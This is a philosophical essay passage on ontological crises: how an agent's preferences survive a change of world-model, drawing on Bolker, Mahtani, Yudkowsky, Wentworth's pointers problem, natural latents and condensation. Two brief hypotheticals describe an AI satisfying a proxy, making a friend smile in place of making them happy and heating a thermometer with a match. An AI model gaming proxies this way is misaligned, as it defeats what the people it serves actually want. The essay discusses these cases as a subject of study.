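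Suppose a Newtonian agent wants a space probe to have a mass of 1 kg. This is worth 10, and any other mass is worth 0. The agent then learns special relativity and has to choose between two probes, which will both travel at 60% of the speed of light:

| | Rest mass | Relativistic mass | Value if rest mass matters | Value if relativistic mass matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 1 kg | 1.25 kg | 10 | 0 |
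| Probe B | 0.8 kg | 1 kg | 0 | 10 |

Both columns of values are coherent, and both agree with everything the agent preferred about probes at rest. The agent could also give both probes a value of 5, or insist that both masses be 1 kg and give both probes a value of 0. Bolker's conditions allow all of these, so the agent needs something other than coherence to choose a probe.

Treating the choice as ordinary uncertainty assumes that there is a fact about whether the agent had wanted a certain rest mass or a certain relativistic mass all along. On that assumption, if the agent had a credence of 0.5 in each, each probe would be worth 5. Field's later paper *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* argues that there is often no such fact, and gives an example from before Newton, when physicists did not distinguish mass from weight. If an object on the moon has more mass but less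 weight than an object on earth, there is no fact about whether it is heavier in the old sense, though it definitely is heavier if it has more of both.

The rival view is that there is always a fact, even if nobody could discover it. Field finds this "beyond belief". He proposes that someone who thinks a question may have no answer can have credences in a statement and its negation that add up to less than 1. On this proposal, an agent certain that there was no fact about which mass it had wanted would give both answers a credence of 0. Averaging over them would give 0/0, as it does for the impossible proposition.

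Splits like this may be rare. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, agrees that definitions of theoretical terms are imprecise but argues that this does not normally make their reference indeterminate. However, an agent can't rule out a split in advance. Field points out that future physicists may find distinctions we have missed, in which case some of our terms are indeterminate without our knowing.

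### Rescuing what was valued

*Ontological Crisis in Humans* begins with a robot that collects spare change around the house. Its utility function is defined on a model of the world made up of everyday objects. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics, and the robot crashes because its utility function can't find any coins. The robot only needs a description of a coin in terms of particles, because coins, unlike souls, are real. One commenter on the essay observes that it is much harder to deal with something that turns out not to exist than with something that turns out not to be fundamental.

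Wei Dai thinks humans are in a similar position to the robot. We treat ourselves, other people and inanimate matter as basic kinds of thing, and in our everyday model a person's pain is like a label attached to that person, but physics has no such labels. We keep functioning because we retain the everyday model and use physics only to improve some of its predictions. Wei Dai calls this clever but doubts it will work in a future where people may have vast numbers of copies or merge into group minds.

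The essay also argues that the problem may have no solution. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness, so they would accept a translation of their values only if it were principled. But our everyday model evolved haphazardly, and there may be no principled way to translate values out of it. One commenter objected that there are too many possible translations. Both could be right, since there may be many translations but no principled way to choose one.

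Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* (2016), by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is more optimistic. Its rule is that if X turns out to consist of Y, we should by default value Y as we valued X. For example, people who value warmth for its own sake might learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Yudkowsky thinks they should conclude that this motion is heat and go on preferring warm summers to cold winters, rather than despair that the universe contains no real heat.

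Yudkowsky accepts that coherence does not require someone to keep valuing warmth after learning that it is the motion of particles. Both outcomes are stable, because someone who has stopped valuing warmth has no wish to value it again, and someone who values it as the motion of particles has no wish to stop. He addresses his argument to people who are still confused, and appeals to their intuition that it would not be sensible to end up valuing nothing. This is a significant concession for the strong version of the artifact claim, because the agent's old preferences and the rules of coherence do not determine its new ones.

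The default also gives less guidance when a value splits. Suppose people had valued the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one thing. Arbital suggests that after learning they are different, people might go on valuing both, or the discovery might change how they feel about one. An agent that valued both kinds of mass still wouldn't know which probe to choose, because each probe has only one of the masses the agent wants.

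When the valued thing doesn't exist, looking for the nearest substitute can be a mistake. Suppose people had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and concluded that caloric made warmth good. The closest thing to caloric in modern physics might be electricity, but it would be silly to value electricity for that reason. Yudkowsky recommends going back to the feelings about warmth that people had before they believed in caloric, and finding what those feelings correspond to. Someone who thought that "good" meant "what God wants" and then stopped believing in God could do the same. The missionary might go back to a concern for people that led her to care about their souls, and feed them instead.

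The usual rule for learning does not recommend this. If she already preferred feeding the hungry in a world without souls, the rule preserves that preference and she needs no rescue. If she was indifferent, the rule keeps her indifferent, and a rescue would give her a preference she did not have. A real missionary's indifference may well have been only a guess, because she had never seriously imagined a world without souls, but we could not tell that from her credences and desirabilities.

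She also needs earlier feelings to go back to. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who are born with a sense that whatever their Hive Queen commands is right because she knows everything. If they discover that she doesn't know everything, they have no earlier feelings to go back to. They might decide to obey a queen who knows a lot, or try to build one who knows as much as possible. The agent that wants a region to be at 20 degrees may be in the same position, since it has only the formula its designers gave it.

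Other writers doubt that human values are clear enough to rescue. In *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans*, Wei Dai observes that our values seem incomplete even in our everyday ontology. For example, we may not know what to choose when a choice affects an unimaginably large number of people. A blog post, *Ontological Crises* (2018), says that discussions of the subject usually use examples where it is fairly obvious what people would want, and describes one where its author does not know. Heat is an easy example because we can picture how moving particles melt ice. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay rejected even that example, arguing that heat as we experience it is basic and that moving particles are only a model of it.

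Yudkowsky does not settle how far back people should go. Someone who believes in private property may wonder whether anyone can own atoms, since our bodies constantly exchange them with the air. If the belief did not depend on a factual mistake, it may be better to carry it over whole than to start again from vague feelings about ownership. Even theories that did depend on mistakes may be worth keeping. For example, the belief that all thinking beings should have rights is not innate, and it may owe something to the belief that God created all souls equal. Yudkowsky also presents, without endorsing it, the opposing argument that most people's moral theories are incoherent, evil or both, so trying to preserve them all would not produce a coherent result. One suggestion is to work out what each approach would lead to and let one person choose between the results. He also gives an objection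 to this, which is that the ancient Greeks might have been horrified to see how little the future would think of a glorious death in battle.

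## Deciding which new proposition is the old one

An agent's desirabilities belong to its propositions, so it can keep them through a change of ontology only if it can tell which of its new propositions are the old ones. This suggests that attaching preferences to propositions moves the problem of ontological crises without solving it. The argument has three premises:

1. An old desirability carries over to a new algebra only if some new proposition counts as the old one.
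2. The axioms of preference do not determine which new proposition that is, or whether there is one.
3. If the axioms do not determine this, a theory of content must. Such a theory explains what makes a proposition the one it is, for example what makes a belief about water and not about some other clear liquid.

An agent with preferences among propositions therefore cannot carry its values over to a new ontology without a theory of content. Ontology identification is the problem of finding what in a new ontology corresponds to the things a goal was about. The agent would still face this problem, but it would belong to semantics instead of decision theory. Kosoy raised much the same worry by asking which language an agent's propositions come from.

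The premise about the axioms is the strongest of the three.

### What the axioms leave open

Bolker's conditions apply to one algebra at a time, and they do not depend on what its propositions are about. Suppose the hiker's credences and desirabilities for "sunny" and "rain" swapped overnight, and those of every proposition built from them changed accordingly. She would hope for rain, and her preferences would still meet all four conditions.

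A rule that connects old credences with new ones can't decide which new proposition is the old one, because it takes that match as an input. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, illustrates this with a counterexample to reverse Bayesianism, the rule that preserves the ratios between old credences. You are staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. You hear singing from the shower and think it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. As far as you know, Bob is the only tenant, so "the singer is Bob" and "the singer is a tenant" both have a credence of 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. Reverse Bayesianism requires the two propositions to stay equally probable. But if the singer were another tenant, the second would be true and the first false, so you have to give that possibility a credence of 0.

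Steele and Stefánsson have a weaker rule, which preserves the ratio of two propositions' probabilities only if the new possibility favours neither. It gives a sensible result here. The landlord and Bob are both ruled out if the singer is someone else, so they must stay equally probable, while "a tenant" can become more probable than "the landlord".

Mahtani then changes the story. Someone is about to toss a fair ten pence coin, and you think the tails side always shows a lion, so "tails" and "lion" both have a credence of 0.5. You then realise that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. The structure is exactly the same, so the weaker rule requires "heads" and "lion" to stay equally probable. If you give Stonehenge 0.2, heads gets 0.4 and tails gets 0.6, which is absurd for a fair coin. These are credences that a sensible person might have:

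| Singer | Before | After | Coin | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | 0.5 | 0.4 | Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bob | 0.5 | 0.4 | Lion | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Another tenant | Not considered | 0.2 | Stonehenge | Not considered | 0.2 |
| A tenant | 0.5 | 0.6 | Tails | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on reverse Bayesianism is likely to work, because the two cases are formally alike and need different answers.

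Values have the same problem. Suppose you had a ticket that paid 10 if the coin landed that way up. Before you knew about Stonehenge, you had no reason to ask whether the ticket was on tails or on the lion. Now a ticket on tails would be worth 5 and a ticket on the lion would be worth 3.

A defender of reverse Bayesianism could object that "the singer is a tenant" becomes a different proposition once you have thought of other tenants. Mahtani warns against relying on this objection too freely, because if every growth in awareness produced a new set of propositions, the rule would have no old ratios to preserve.

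Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to Mahtani by separating two steps. The agent first revises its awareness, which includes identifying propositions in its new algebra with old ones. It then extends its credences, and a reformulated reverse Bayesianism can handle cases like these at this second step. We could say, for example, that the old algebra contained one proposition with two names. In the flat case, its successor is "the singer is Bob", so the agent preserves the ratio between its credences in Bob and the landlord being the singer. In the coin case, its successor is "the coin lands tails", so the agent preserves the ratio between its credences in tails and heads.

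Roussos's model leaves open how agents make these identifications. The paper proposes that they do so conservatively, keeping any earlier reasoning about the structure of their awareness that the discovery has not disturbed. This seems to fit both cases. You gave tails 0.5 because the coin was fair and had two sides, and the engraving does not change that. You gave "a tenant" 0.5 because you thought there were only two people it could be, and you no longer think so. But these reasons for treating the two cases differently are about coins and flats, and an agent's credences and desirabilities do not contain them.

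### Attitudes the agent already had

An agent would not need to match new propositions to old ones if it already had attitudes to the new ones, and Mahtani thinks it often does. In another version of the story, you run the kitchen tap, which upsets the shower, and the singer shouts to the landlord that Bob and the singer are both tenants and have rights. If this is your first visit and the place looks like shared accommodation, you are mildly surprised. If you are an old friend of Bob and the landlord and have stayed many times, you are astonished. The possibility of a second tenant had not occurred to you in either case, so Mahtani explains the difference by an attitude you already held unconsciously.

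If you had such credences all along, ordinary learning can explain how your conscious credences change. Perhaps something in the tone of the singing made you think of another tenant and was also evidence that there was one. Desirabilities could work the same way. The hiker who discovers two routes to the coast may always have been disposed to prefer the cliffs.

Mahtani does not extend this account to radically new concepts, and quantum physics would be one for an agent that had only known classical atoms. Dispositions also do not distinguish a good match from a bad one. If the agent in the corridor responds to the fifth cell by adopting a mirror-image map and walking to the wrong end, it was already disposed to do that.

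*Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) instead models an agent that knows it may be unaware of some propositions and represents them with shadow propositions, such as q and q′. Each state that the agent considers possible specifies whether its shadow propositions are true, but the agent has only a vague idea of what they are. When the agent becomes aware of a new proposition, p, it decides which shadow proposition p had been and replaces it with p. If the agent is unsure, it makes several versions of the state and divides the state's probability among them. It discards any state with no shadow proposition for p to replace.

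In one example, the agent is certain that q is true and q′ is false. It then becomes aware of p. It has a credence of α that p is what it had been representing as q, and 1 − α that p is what it had been representing as q′, so its credence in p is α. The old model does not contain α, because the agent could not have had a view on how to interpret p before it had thought of p.

Halpern and Piermont discuss only beliefs, but we can add values. Suppose the agent thought q and q′ equally likely to be true and gave them desirabilities of 10 and −10. If α is the same in every state, then

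V(p) = α × 10 + (1 − α) × (−10) = 20α − 10.

So p is worth 8 if α is 0.9 and −8 if α is 0.1. The agent's old desirabilities have not changed, but whether p is good news depends entirely on the match.

Shadow propositions do not help an agent that was certain it had thought of everything, because the model then does not constrain its new beliefs. They also leave out the hardest cases, such as an old proposition about mass splitting in two, because each new basic proposition replaces a different shadow and the propositions the agent already understood stay the same.

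Still, the model weakens the premise that some new proposition must count as the old one, because an agent can use several candidates and give each a weight. De Blanc's map similarly divided the middle cell of the new corridor between two old cells. The argument holds even so, because the agent needs some way to set the weights.

### Water before and after chemistry

Suppose a woman in 1750 gives "there is water in the well" a desirability of 10. She then learns chemistry, including that water is H₂O. Theories of content differ on what happens to the proposition she valued.

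If a proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true, she may have nothing to translate. Many philosophers, following Saul Kripke, hold that water is H₂O in every possible world, because a substance that wasn't H₂O would only resemble water. "There is water in the well" and "there is H₂O in the well" are then true in exactly the same worlds, so they express the same proposition, and she already valued it in 1750.

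This is too easy, because "Water is H₂O" would be true in every world. That makes it the tautology, so she would have been certain of it before anyone had heard of hydrogen. Elliott (2018), in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*, describes a more general difficulty. Models of belief based on possible worlds do not easily allow for propositions that an agent cannot entertain.

People also value one state of affairs differently under different names. Suppose that before the woman learns any chemistry, a stranger tells her there is H₂O in the well. She has credence 0.2 that "H₂O" names water and 0.8 that it names something harmful, worth −5. "There is H₂O in the well" is then worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−5) = −2 to her. Her attitude is reasonable, but if this sentence and "There is water in the well" express one proposition, V cannot give it both −2 and 10.

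Mahtani argues in *The Objects of Credence* that credences depend in this way on how we pick out the things they are about, and that decision theorists and welfare economists have paid too little attention to this dependence. In an example of this kind, one of two sisters, Ann and Bea, has a rare illness, and nobody knows which. One policy gives each sister 4, and another gives 10 to the ill sister and nothing to the other. If we think of them as Ann and Bea, each can expect 5 from the second policy, so it is better for both. If we think of them as the ill sister and the well sister, the second policy is better for the ill sister and worse for the well one. A rule that favours whatever is better for everyone in expectation therefore needs to specify how to pick people out.

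We could avoid the trouble by allowing worlds that are possible as far as the woman can tell, including some where water is not H₂O. The two sentences would then express different propositions. But these worlds are the possibilities she recognises, and she recognises new ones when she learns chemistry, so we would have to match the old worlds with the new.

Other theories attach preferences to sentences. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, start from programs instead of a list of states and outcomes. A program is either a basic action or has the form "if t then a else b", where a and b are programs and the test t is a sentence in a simple language. One example is "if there is water in the well then drink, else walk on". Blume and colleagues construct the states and outcomes from the agent's preferences among programs, so both are as subjective as the agent's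 credences and utilities. *Language-based Decisions* (2021), a later version, also builds the basic actions from sentences. The action do(φ) makes the sentence φ true, and the theory has to derive, for each state the agent might be in, which state the agent thinks the action would lead to.

A theory of this kind can handle two names for the same thing. "Drink if there is water in the well" and "drink if there is H₂O in the well" are different programs, so the woman can prefer one to the other until she learns that the tests are equivalent. Blume and colleagues use the same feature to represent framing effects, where people's choices depend on how their options are worded. When the woman learns chemistry, the sentence about water stays in her language, and she can go on valuing it.

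Keeping a sentence may not be enough. The agent can keep both of the sentences that once described the third cell of de Blanc's corridor after it discovers a fifth cell, but it still has to choose between two cells. It can also keep "the probe has a mass of 1 kg" after the move to special relativity, but it still has to choose between two probes.

In a related example from Steele and Stefánsson, some nineteenth-century physicists hear of special relativity for the first time, and it changes how confident they are that the speed of light will be the same however fast the observer is moving. From the physicists' own point of view, this is the same hypothesis as before. Steele and Stefánsson therefore find it rather ad hoc to claim that the sentence expresses a new proposition once special relativity is available, and that credence in the old one has not really changed. In their model, basic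 propositions have no built-in interpretation. Each proposition corresponds to a set of possibilities, and the set can change as the agent's awareness grows while the proposition stays the same. This is a convenient way to describe changing credences, but it assumes the identity of propositions over time without explaining it.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam thought that content depends partly on an agent's surroundings. *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) describes an imaginary planet called Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes and rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula, abbreviated to XYZ. In 1750, a person on Earth and a twin on Twin Earth could have been alike in every internal respect relevant to what they meant. Putnam argues that "water" still referred to H₂O when the person on Earth used it and to XYZ when the twin did, because each used it for the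 kind of liquid found around them.

If Putnam is right, the woman learns from chemistry what she had valued all along. A match can also be wrong without her being able to notice. XYZ would have passed every test she knew in 1750 but would not have been water.

Her surroundings may not settle every case. Heavy water contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, in place of the ordinary kind. It looks like ordinary water, but mammals die if it replaces about half the water in their bodies. The woman's well held almost entirely ordinary water, with a trace of heavy water, so it is unclear whether a well full of heavy water would have counted as what she valued. The philosopher Joseph LaPorte has argued that a word's earlier use often leaves such questions open, and that scientists answer them by making the word more precise. The missionary has a different problem, because there were never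 any souls around her for the word "soul" to apply to.

Putnam's theory is also hard to reconcile with a theory that starts from preferences. Two people in 1750 who were alike internally would have ranked everything alike, as far as anyone could tell from their choices. If one valued H₂O and the other XYZ, no one could have discovered the difference from their preferences.

Even a perfect theory of content might not determine how an agent should carry over its values. Suppose two women both used "water" for H₂O, and someone offers them a flask of XYZ that is just as good to drink. One wanted water because she was thirsty, so she should accept. The other wanted it for a ceremony that has to use the same substance her ancestors used, so she should refuse. They mean the same thing by "water" but care about different things. So the premise that a theory of content must settle the match is too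 strong. Such a theory can identify which new proposition has the old content, but the agent may have a good reason to move its value to another one.

### Finding the counterpart of someone else's proposition

So far, a single agent has had to match its earlier propositions with its later ones. An AI's designers may have to match their propositions with the AI's, because they describe a goal, such as making diamonds, in their own ontology, while the AI plans with one it has learned.

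John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, described the problem for human values in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). Much of what people value consists of latent variables, which are things in their model of the world that they infer rather than observe directly. A person who wants a friend to be happy sees the friend smile and infers the happiness. An AI that maximised this person's estimate of the friend's happiness could succeed by making the friend smile. To make the friend happy, the AI needs to know what in the world, or in its own model, corresponds to happiness in the person's model, and there may be nothing that does.

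In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), Demski separates Wentworth's problem from several related ones. For example, people may be unable to write down what they value, and their behaviour may fit many different sets of values. Both problems make it hard to find out what someone's utility function is. Wentworth's problem remains even if the AI has an exact copy of that function, because the function's inputs are variables in a human's model and the AI's knowledge is about other variables.

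For example, suppose an engineer gives "the bridge is safe" a desirability of 10 and judges safety by load tests and visible cracks. An AI that models the steel atom by atom could run a copy of the engineer's model on the test results to calculate how likely the bridge is to be safe. But this calculation would leave out a flaw that the AI knew about and no test had revealed, so the bridge would count as safe until it fell. To use its knowledge of the flaw, the AI would have to know which arrangements of atoms make a bridge safe in the engineer's sense.

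Replacing the engineer's utility function with desirabilities does not help. "The bridge is safe" is a proposition in her algebra, while the AI's algebra consists of propositions about atoms, and Bolker's conditions do not determine which of those propositions corresponds to hers.

### Adding physics beneath the old propositions

The best reply to the relocation argument is that an agent can keep its high-level propositions and add physics beneath them, instead of exchanging one ontology for another. Wei Dai thinks people do this with their everyday model. The old algebra is then part of the new one, and every old proposition is its own counterpart. According to de Canson, all awareness growth works this way.

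The woman in 1750 could keep "there is water in the well", with its desirability of 10, and go on recognising water by its look and taste. Chemistry would add propositions such as "the liquid in the well is H₂O", together with credences that link them to the old ones. Suppose a well without water is worth 0, and she thinks that if the liquid is H₂O, it is water with probability 0.99. Then

V(the liquid is H₂O) = 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 9.9.

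She has worked out the value of a chemical proposition from the value of an everyday one without having to decide whether they were the same proposition. She needed a credence, which she could get from experience, but not a theory of content.

The calculation assumes that she does not care about chemistry for its own sake, so water is worth 10 to her whatever it consists of. Coherence does not require this assumption, but it is a natural default, and she can drop it if she discovers that some kinds of water are bad for her.

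The reply works only if the agent can recognise what it valued without the theory it has given up. The woman can recognise water without any chemistry, and the agent in the corridor can see the right end however many cells there are. De Blanc's temperature agent cannot do this, because its whole goal is a formula about the motion of atoms. Its designers could have given it "the region is at 20 degrees" as a basic proposition, with several kinds of evidence for it, such as thermometer readings and the pressure of gas in a sealed jar. It could then have changed its physics and kept the proposition.

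Each old proposition must also remain possible, and it must not split into new propositions that differ in truth value in the situations the agent cares about. The missionary can keep "souls are saved" in her algebra only as something she thinks false or impossible. The Newtonian agent can keep "the probe has a mass of 1 kg" for probes at rest, but not for probes at 60% of the speed of light.

Finally, the agent needs credences that link its physics to its high-level propositions, and this is where ontology identification can return. For wells and thermometers, it can learn these credences by checking. Work on natural latents suggests that every good model of the world must contain certain variables. If variables like "water" are among them, the agent has less to learn. But it cannot always check. Suppose an agent cares about how many people are happy and must evaluate a group mind formed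 from a thousand merged copies of one person. It may know everything about the physics of this mind and still have no evidence about whether it is one person or a thousand. The agent has kept the proposition "a thousand people are happy", but it cannot find out whether it is true.

An AI that learns its model from raw data may have no high-level propositions to keep. Its designers would have to add their own, such as "the bridge is safe", to its algebra and connect them to the right lower-level facts, such as facts about steel. This is the problem Wentworth described.

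## When translation between ontologies is guaranteed

A change of ontology could not harm an agent's goal if every good model had to contain whatever the goal was about. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove something close to this for certain variables. If a new model makes the same predictions as the old one and fully explains them, those variables can be worked out from it, whatever terms it uses.

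### Two models with the same predictions

In Wentworth and Lorell's setting, Alice and Bob each have a model of two observations, X₁ and X₂. Alice explains them with a latent variable L, which she infers rather than observes, and Bob uses a different one, K. Both give the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about everything else.

Each latent variable must account for all the dependence between the two observations. Once Alice knows L, learning X₁ gives her no further information about X₂, and the same holds for Bob and K. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation.

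Alice wants a guarantee that K will determine L, whichever K Bob has chosen. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee if and only if L meets a second condition, redundancy, which means that X₁ and X₂ each determine L on their own. They call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent.

Suppose a region is at either 15 or 20 degrees, and a thermometer at each end has its own random error of up to one degree. The temperature mediates between the two readings, because the errors are independent. It is also redundant, because either reading is enough to tell 15 from 20. If Alice uses classical physics and Bob uses quantum physics, Bob's variable might have a hundred values, but each must correspond to just one temperature.

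Alice can find out which just by asking Bob what readings he expects for each value of K. "The region is at 20 degrees" then has a counterpart in Bob's model, namely "K has one of the values for which the thermometers should read about 20". She can give this proposition the same desirability she gave the original without a theory of content, so the relocation argument fails in this case. Unlike de Blanc's map, hers never has to split a new state between two old ones.

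The two agents need observations that can be described in both ontologies. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, a gas in equilibrium, the observations are the low-level states of well-separated chunks. If those states are positions of classical atoms, a quantum physicist has no predictions about them that could match the other agent's.

### Why one variable determines the other

The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Since L is redundant, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

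L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Given any value of K, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Both equal L, so L is independent of itself given K. This is possible only if no uncertainty about L remains once K is known, so K determines L.

This argument uses only the redundancy of L and the fact that K mediates. Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, and it mediates trivially because once X₁ is known, X₂ gives no further information about it. So if every K that mediates determines L, then X₁ must determine L, and by the same reasoning so must X₂.

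Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. Suppose two rain gauges in a distant field each read "wet" half the time and agree 90% of the time. Alice explains this by assuming that it sometimes rains there and that each gauge is right about 95% of the time. Bob uses the first gauge's reading as his latent variable. He predicts the gauges exactly as well as Alice does, but if she wants rain, nothing in his model corresponds to it. Each gauge is too unreliable to determine whether it rained, so rain is not redundant. With a hundred gauges in each half of the field, rain would be very nearly redundant.

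### When the conditions hold approximately

Real variables rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. A bit is the uncertainty about one toss of a fair coin. Let ε_red be a limit on the uncertainty about L that remains after seeing either observation alone. Let ε_med be the mediation error, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true distribution and one in which X₁ and X₂ are independent given K. Then the uncertainty about L that remains once we know K is at most

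ε_med + 2ε_red.

In their worked example, Carol tosses a coin in two batches of 1,000. She considers every bias equally likely. Let K be the bias, and let L be whether the first batch contains more heads or more tails. The bias mediates exactly, so ε_med is 0. The second batch usually has the same majority as the first, and it leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about L on average. The theorem therefore limits the uncertainty about L given the bias to about 0.12 bits. Since the first batch determines its own majority without error, we can count the redundancy error once instead of twice, which lowers the limit to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

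These are averages over all the biases Carol considers possible. For coins with a bias within 0.01 of one half, the uncertainty is about 0.94 bits, so knowing the bias is almost no help. A translation can be excellent on average and still fail in the cases an agent encounters, and an agent that acts on its goals partly chooses those cases.

The size of the batches matters as well. One toss reveals very little about a coin's bias, so the bias is not redundant across single tosses. For 1,000 rolls of a die, Wentworth and Lorell treat the bias as redundant in a weaker sense, because any 999 of the rolls give about the same estimate of it. But the error bound they prove grows with the number of observations, so they recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one observation and the next 500 as another. They expect the bias to be an approximate natural latent between these two. We still have to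 round the bias, because 500 rolls don't determine it exactly. Some error remains whether we round coarsely, which leaves the two batches sharing information about where the bias lies within its interval, or finely, which means a batch no longer determines the rounded value.

### Changes of ontology that the theorem does not cover

The four-cell and five-cell models of de Blanc's corridor give different numbers of moves from one end to the other. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob have no such disagreement about X₁ and X₂, so it does not apply to the corridor.

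Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could still use the guarantee to check whether a concept will outlast their theory, by looking at parts of the world that the theory predicts correctly. Newtonian mass might pass such a test. At everyday speeds, we can work out an object's mass from how it stretches a spring or rebounds in a collision, and special relativity predicts practically the same results. So a relativistic model that explains these results must determine the Newtonian mass of a slow object. But rest mass and relativistic mass both match Newtonian mass at low speeds. The guarantee covers the speeds at which the Newtonian agent already knew what it wanted, and doesn't help the agent choose between two probes at 60% of the speed of light.

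The theorem also covers only prediction, not action. In the temperature example, Bob could have used the first thermometer's reading as his latent variable. "The region is at 20 degrees" would then translate into "the first thermometer reads about 20". The two statements are true together as long as nobody interferes. But an agent pursuing the translated goal could achieve it by warming the thermometer with a match. The two thermometers' readings would then no longer agree, and the translation depended on that agreement. To rule this out, Alice and Bob would also have to agree on what happens when someone interferes.

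Valued things may also have too little effect on observations. No observation determines whether the lamp in the sealed box is on, and a model without the lamp predicts every observation as well as a model with it.

### Whether concepts converge

Wentworth and Lorell hope to explain why different minds use similar concepts. Babies learn new words from a few examples, so they must have identified most of the likely meanings beforehand. Neural networks trained separately also often develop similar internal representations. A natural latent is both the least information that mediates between a set of observations and the most information that is redundant across them. Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect systems with limited capacity or unreliable inputs to represent natural latents where they exist.

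This is a plausible tendency, but the theorem does not establish it. Bob's variable must determine Alice's, but he may never think in her terms. His K could be a huge, complicated description from which her concept can be calculated, just as a text can be recovered from its compressed file.

In *Condensation* (2025), Demski points out that dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual scheme on them. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on X₁ and X₂, so they already share part of an ontology. Demski also reports that Sam Eisenstat finds Wentworth's approach too objective, because it suggests that there is one correct way to represent the world. A reader of Demski's essay worried that mathematical theories of this kind rest on questionable assumptions, which narrow the theorems in ways that are easy to overlook.

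### Matching whole systems of concepts

Eisenstat's own theory, condensation, compares systems of many latent variables. Demski explains it with the analogy of an information desk, where a clerk answers questions from notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When visitors ask several questions at once, the clerk has to fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that the clerk never fetches more text than necessary.

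Kirchner's *Elementary condensation* (2026) has an example with three words. A fair coin determines their topic, animals or tools. Each word is then "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools, with equal probability. So each word carries two bits of information, one of which is the topic. The table compares three ways of organising this information, by the number of bits the clerk has to fetch:

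| Question | Least possible | No shared notebook | Topic notebook for all three words | Topic notebook for words 2 and 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one word | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the topic notebook for all three words achieves the minimum for every question, which makes it part of what Eisenstat calls a perfect condensation. The notebooks serve as latent variables. Suppose the variables that contribute to an observation are always enough to reconstruct it. Then, according to Gillen and Chiang's *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (2026), a condensation is perfect if it has two properties. First, each observation determines every variable that contributes to it, as "cat" determines that the topic is animals. Second, each variable depends directly only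 on variables that contribute to all the same observations and at least one more.

Suppose two agents have perfect condensations of the same observations. Eisenstat proved that, for any group of observations, the variables that contribute to every member of the group together contain the same information in both agents' models. Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this result, in which one variable contributes to every observation and each of the others contributes to only one.

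The match is between bundles of variables, and single variables may not have counterparts. One agent might record whether the first word is one of "cat" and "hammer", while another records whether it is one of "cat" and "saw". Neither record determines the other on its own, but each does when combined with the topic. If the second agent wants the first word to be "cat" or "saw", it can state this goal in the first agent's terms only by combining two of the first agent's concepts, the record and the topic.

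Demski notes that perfect condensation is not always possible. Suppose we toss two fair coins and also record whether they match. Any two of these three facts determine the third, but no two of them share any information, so there is nothing to put in a shared notebook. The clerk has to fetch three bits to report all three facts, although two would be enough to work them out.

Eisenstat also proved a more general theorem for cases where the conditions don't fully hold, though its guarantee weakens as they fail. Eisenstat's *Research directions in condensation* (2026) outlines when the theorem still gives a useful match. Any large enough part of the observations a variable contributes to must nearly determine that variable, and the variables must be nearly independent apart from what they have in common. If the variables in each model also contribute to clearly different sets of observations,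 the two models' concepts match one to one. Without that last condition, the guarantee is only that a small set of concepts in one model determines each concept in the other.

Eisenstat's example of the weaker match is a random walk, in which someone repeatedly steps left or right at random. One agent might summarise the walk by the position at its midpoint, then at the midpoint of each half, and so on. Another might divide the walk at different times. Both summaries are reasonable, but they may have no positions in common. We can still estimate each position in one summary from a few more detailed ones in the other. An agent that wanted the walker to be on the left halfway through could usually translate its goal, but only approximately, and it would need several new concepts to replace one old one.

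Tests on data have barely begun. Kirchner generated sequences of eight items from seven known concepts and tried to recover the concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a common tool for finding features inside neural networks. Its features achieved 86% of the possible improvement in the condensation score over storing each item separately. On random passages from the web, no method Kirchner tried produced a real improvement. Kirchner suspects that the choice of observations caused this, because positions in a random passage share little structure, while grammatical units might share more. Kirchner has not yet tested whether two good condensations agree, which is the claim that matters for carrying concepts over.

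Choosing different observations can also remove a concept. In *Condensation and relevance* (2026), Demski considers a version of the theory that counts the symbols in actual messages instead of average information. If the observations are single coin tosses, the coin's bias is of no use, because recording a toss takes at least one symbol however biased the coin is. The bias becomes worth recording when the observations are long runs of tosses. Two agents who tossed the same coin might therefore differ over whether it has a bias, just because they grouped the tosses differently.

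### When the new model predicts better

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong starts from the case that natural latents don't cover, where the new model predicts better than the old one. In *Technical model refinement formalism* (2020), he defines a model by its features (such as temperature), the set E of environments it covers, and a probability distribution Q over E. Each environment is a combination of feature values. The new model has its own features, environments E* and distribution Q*.

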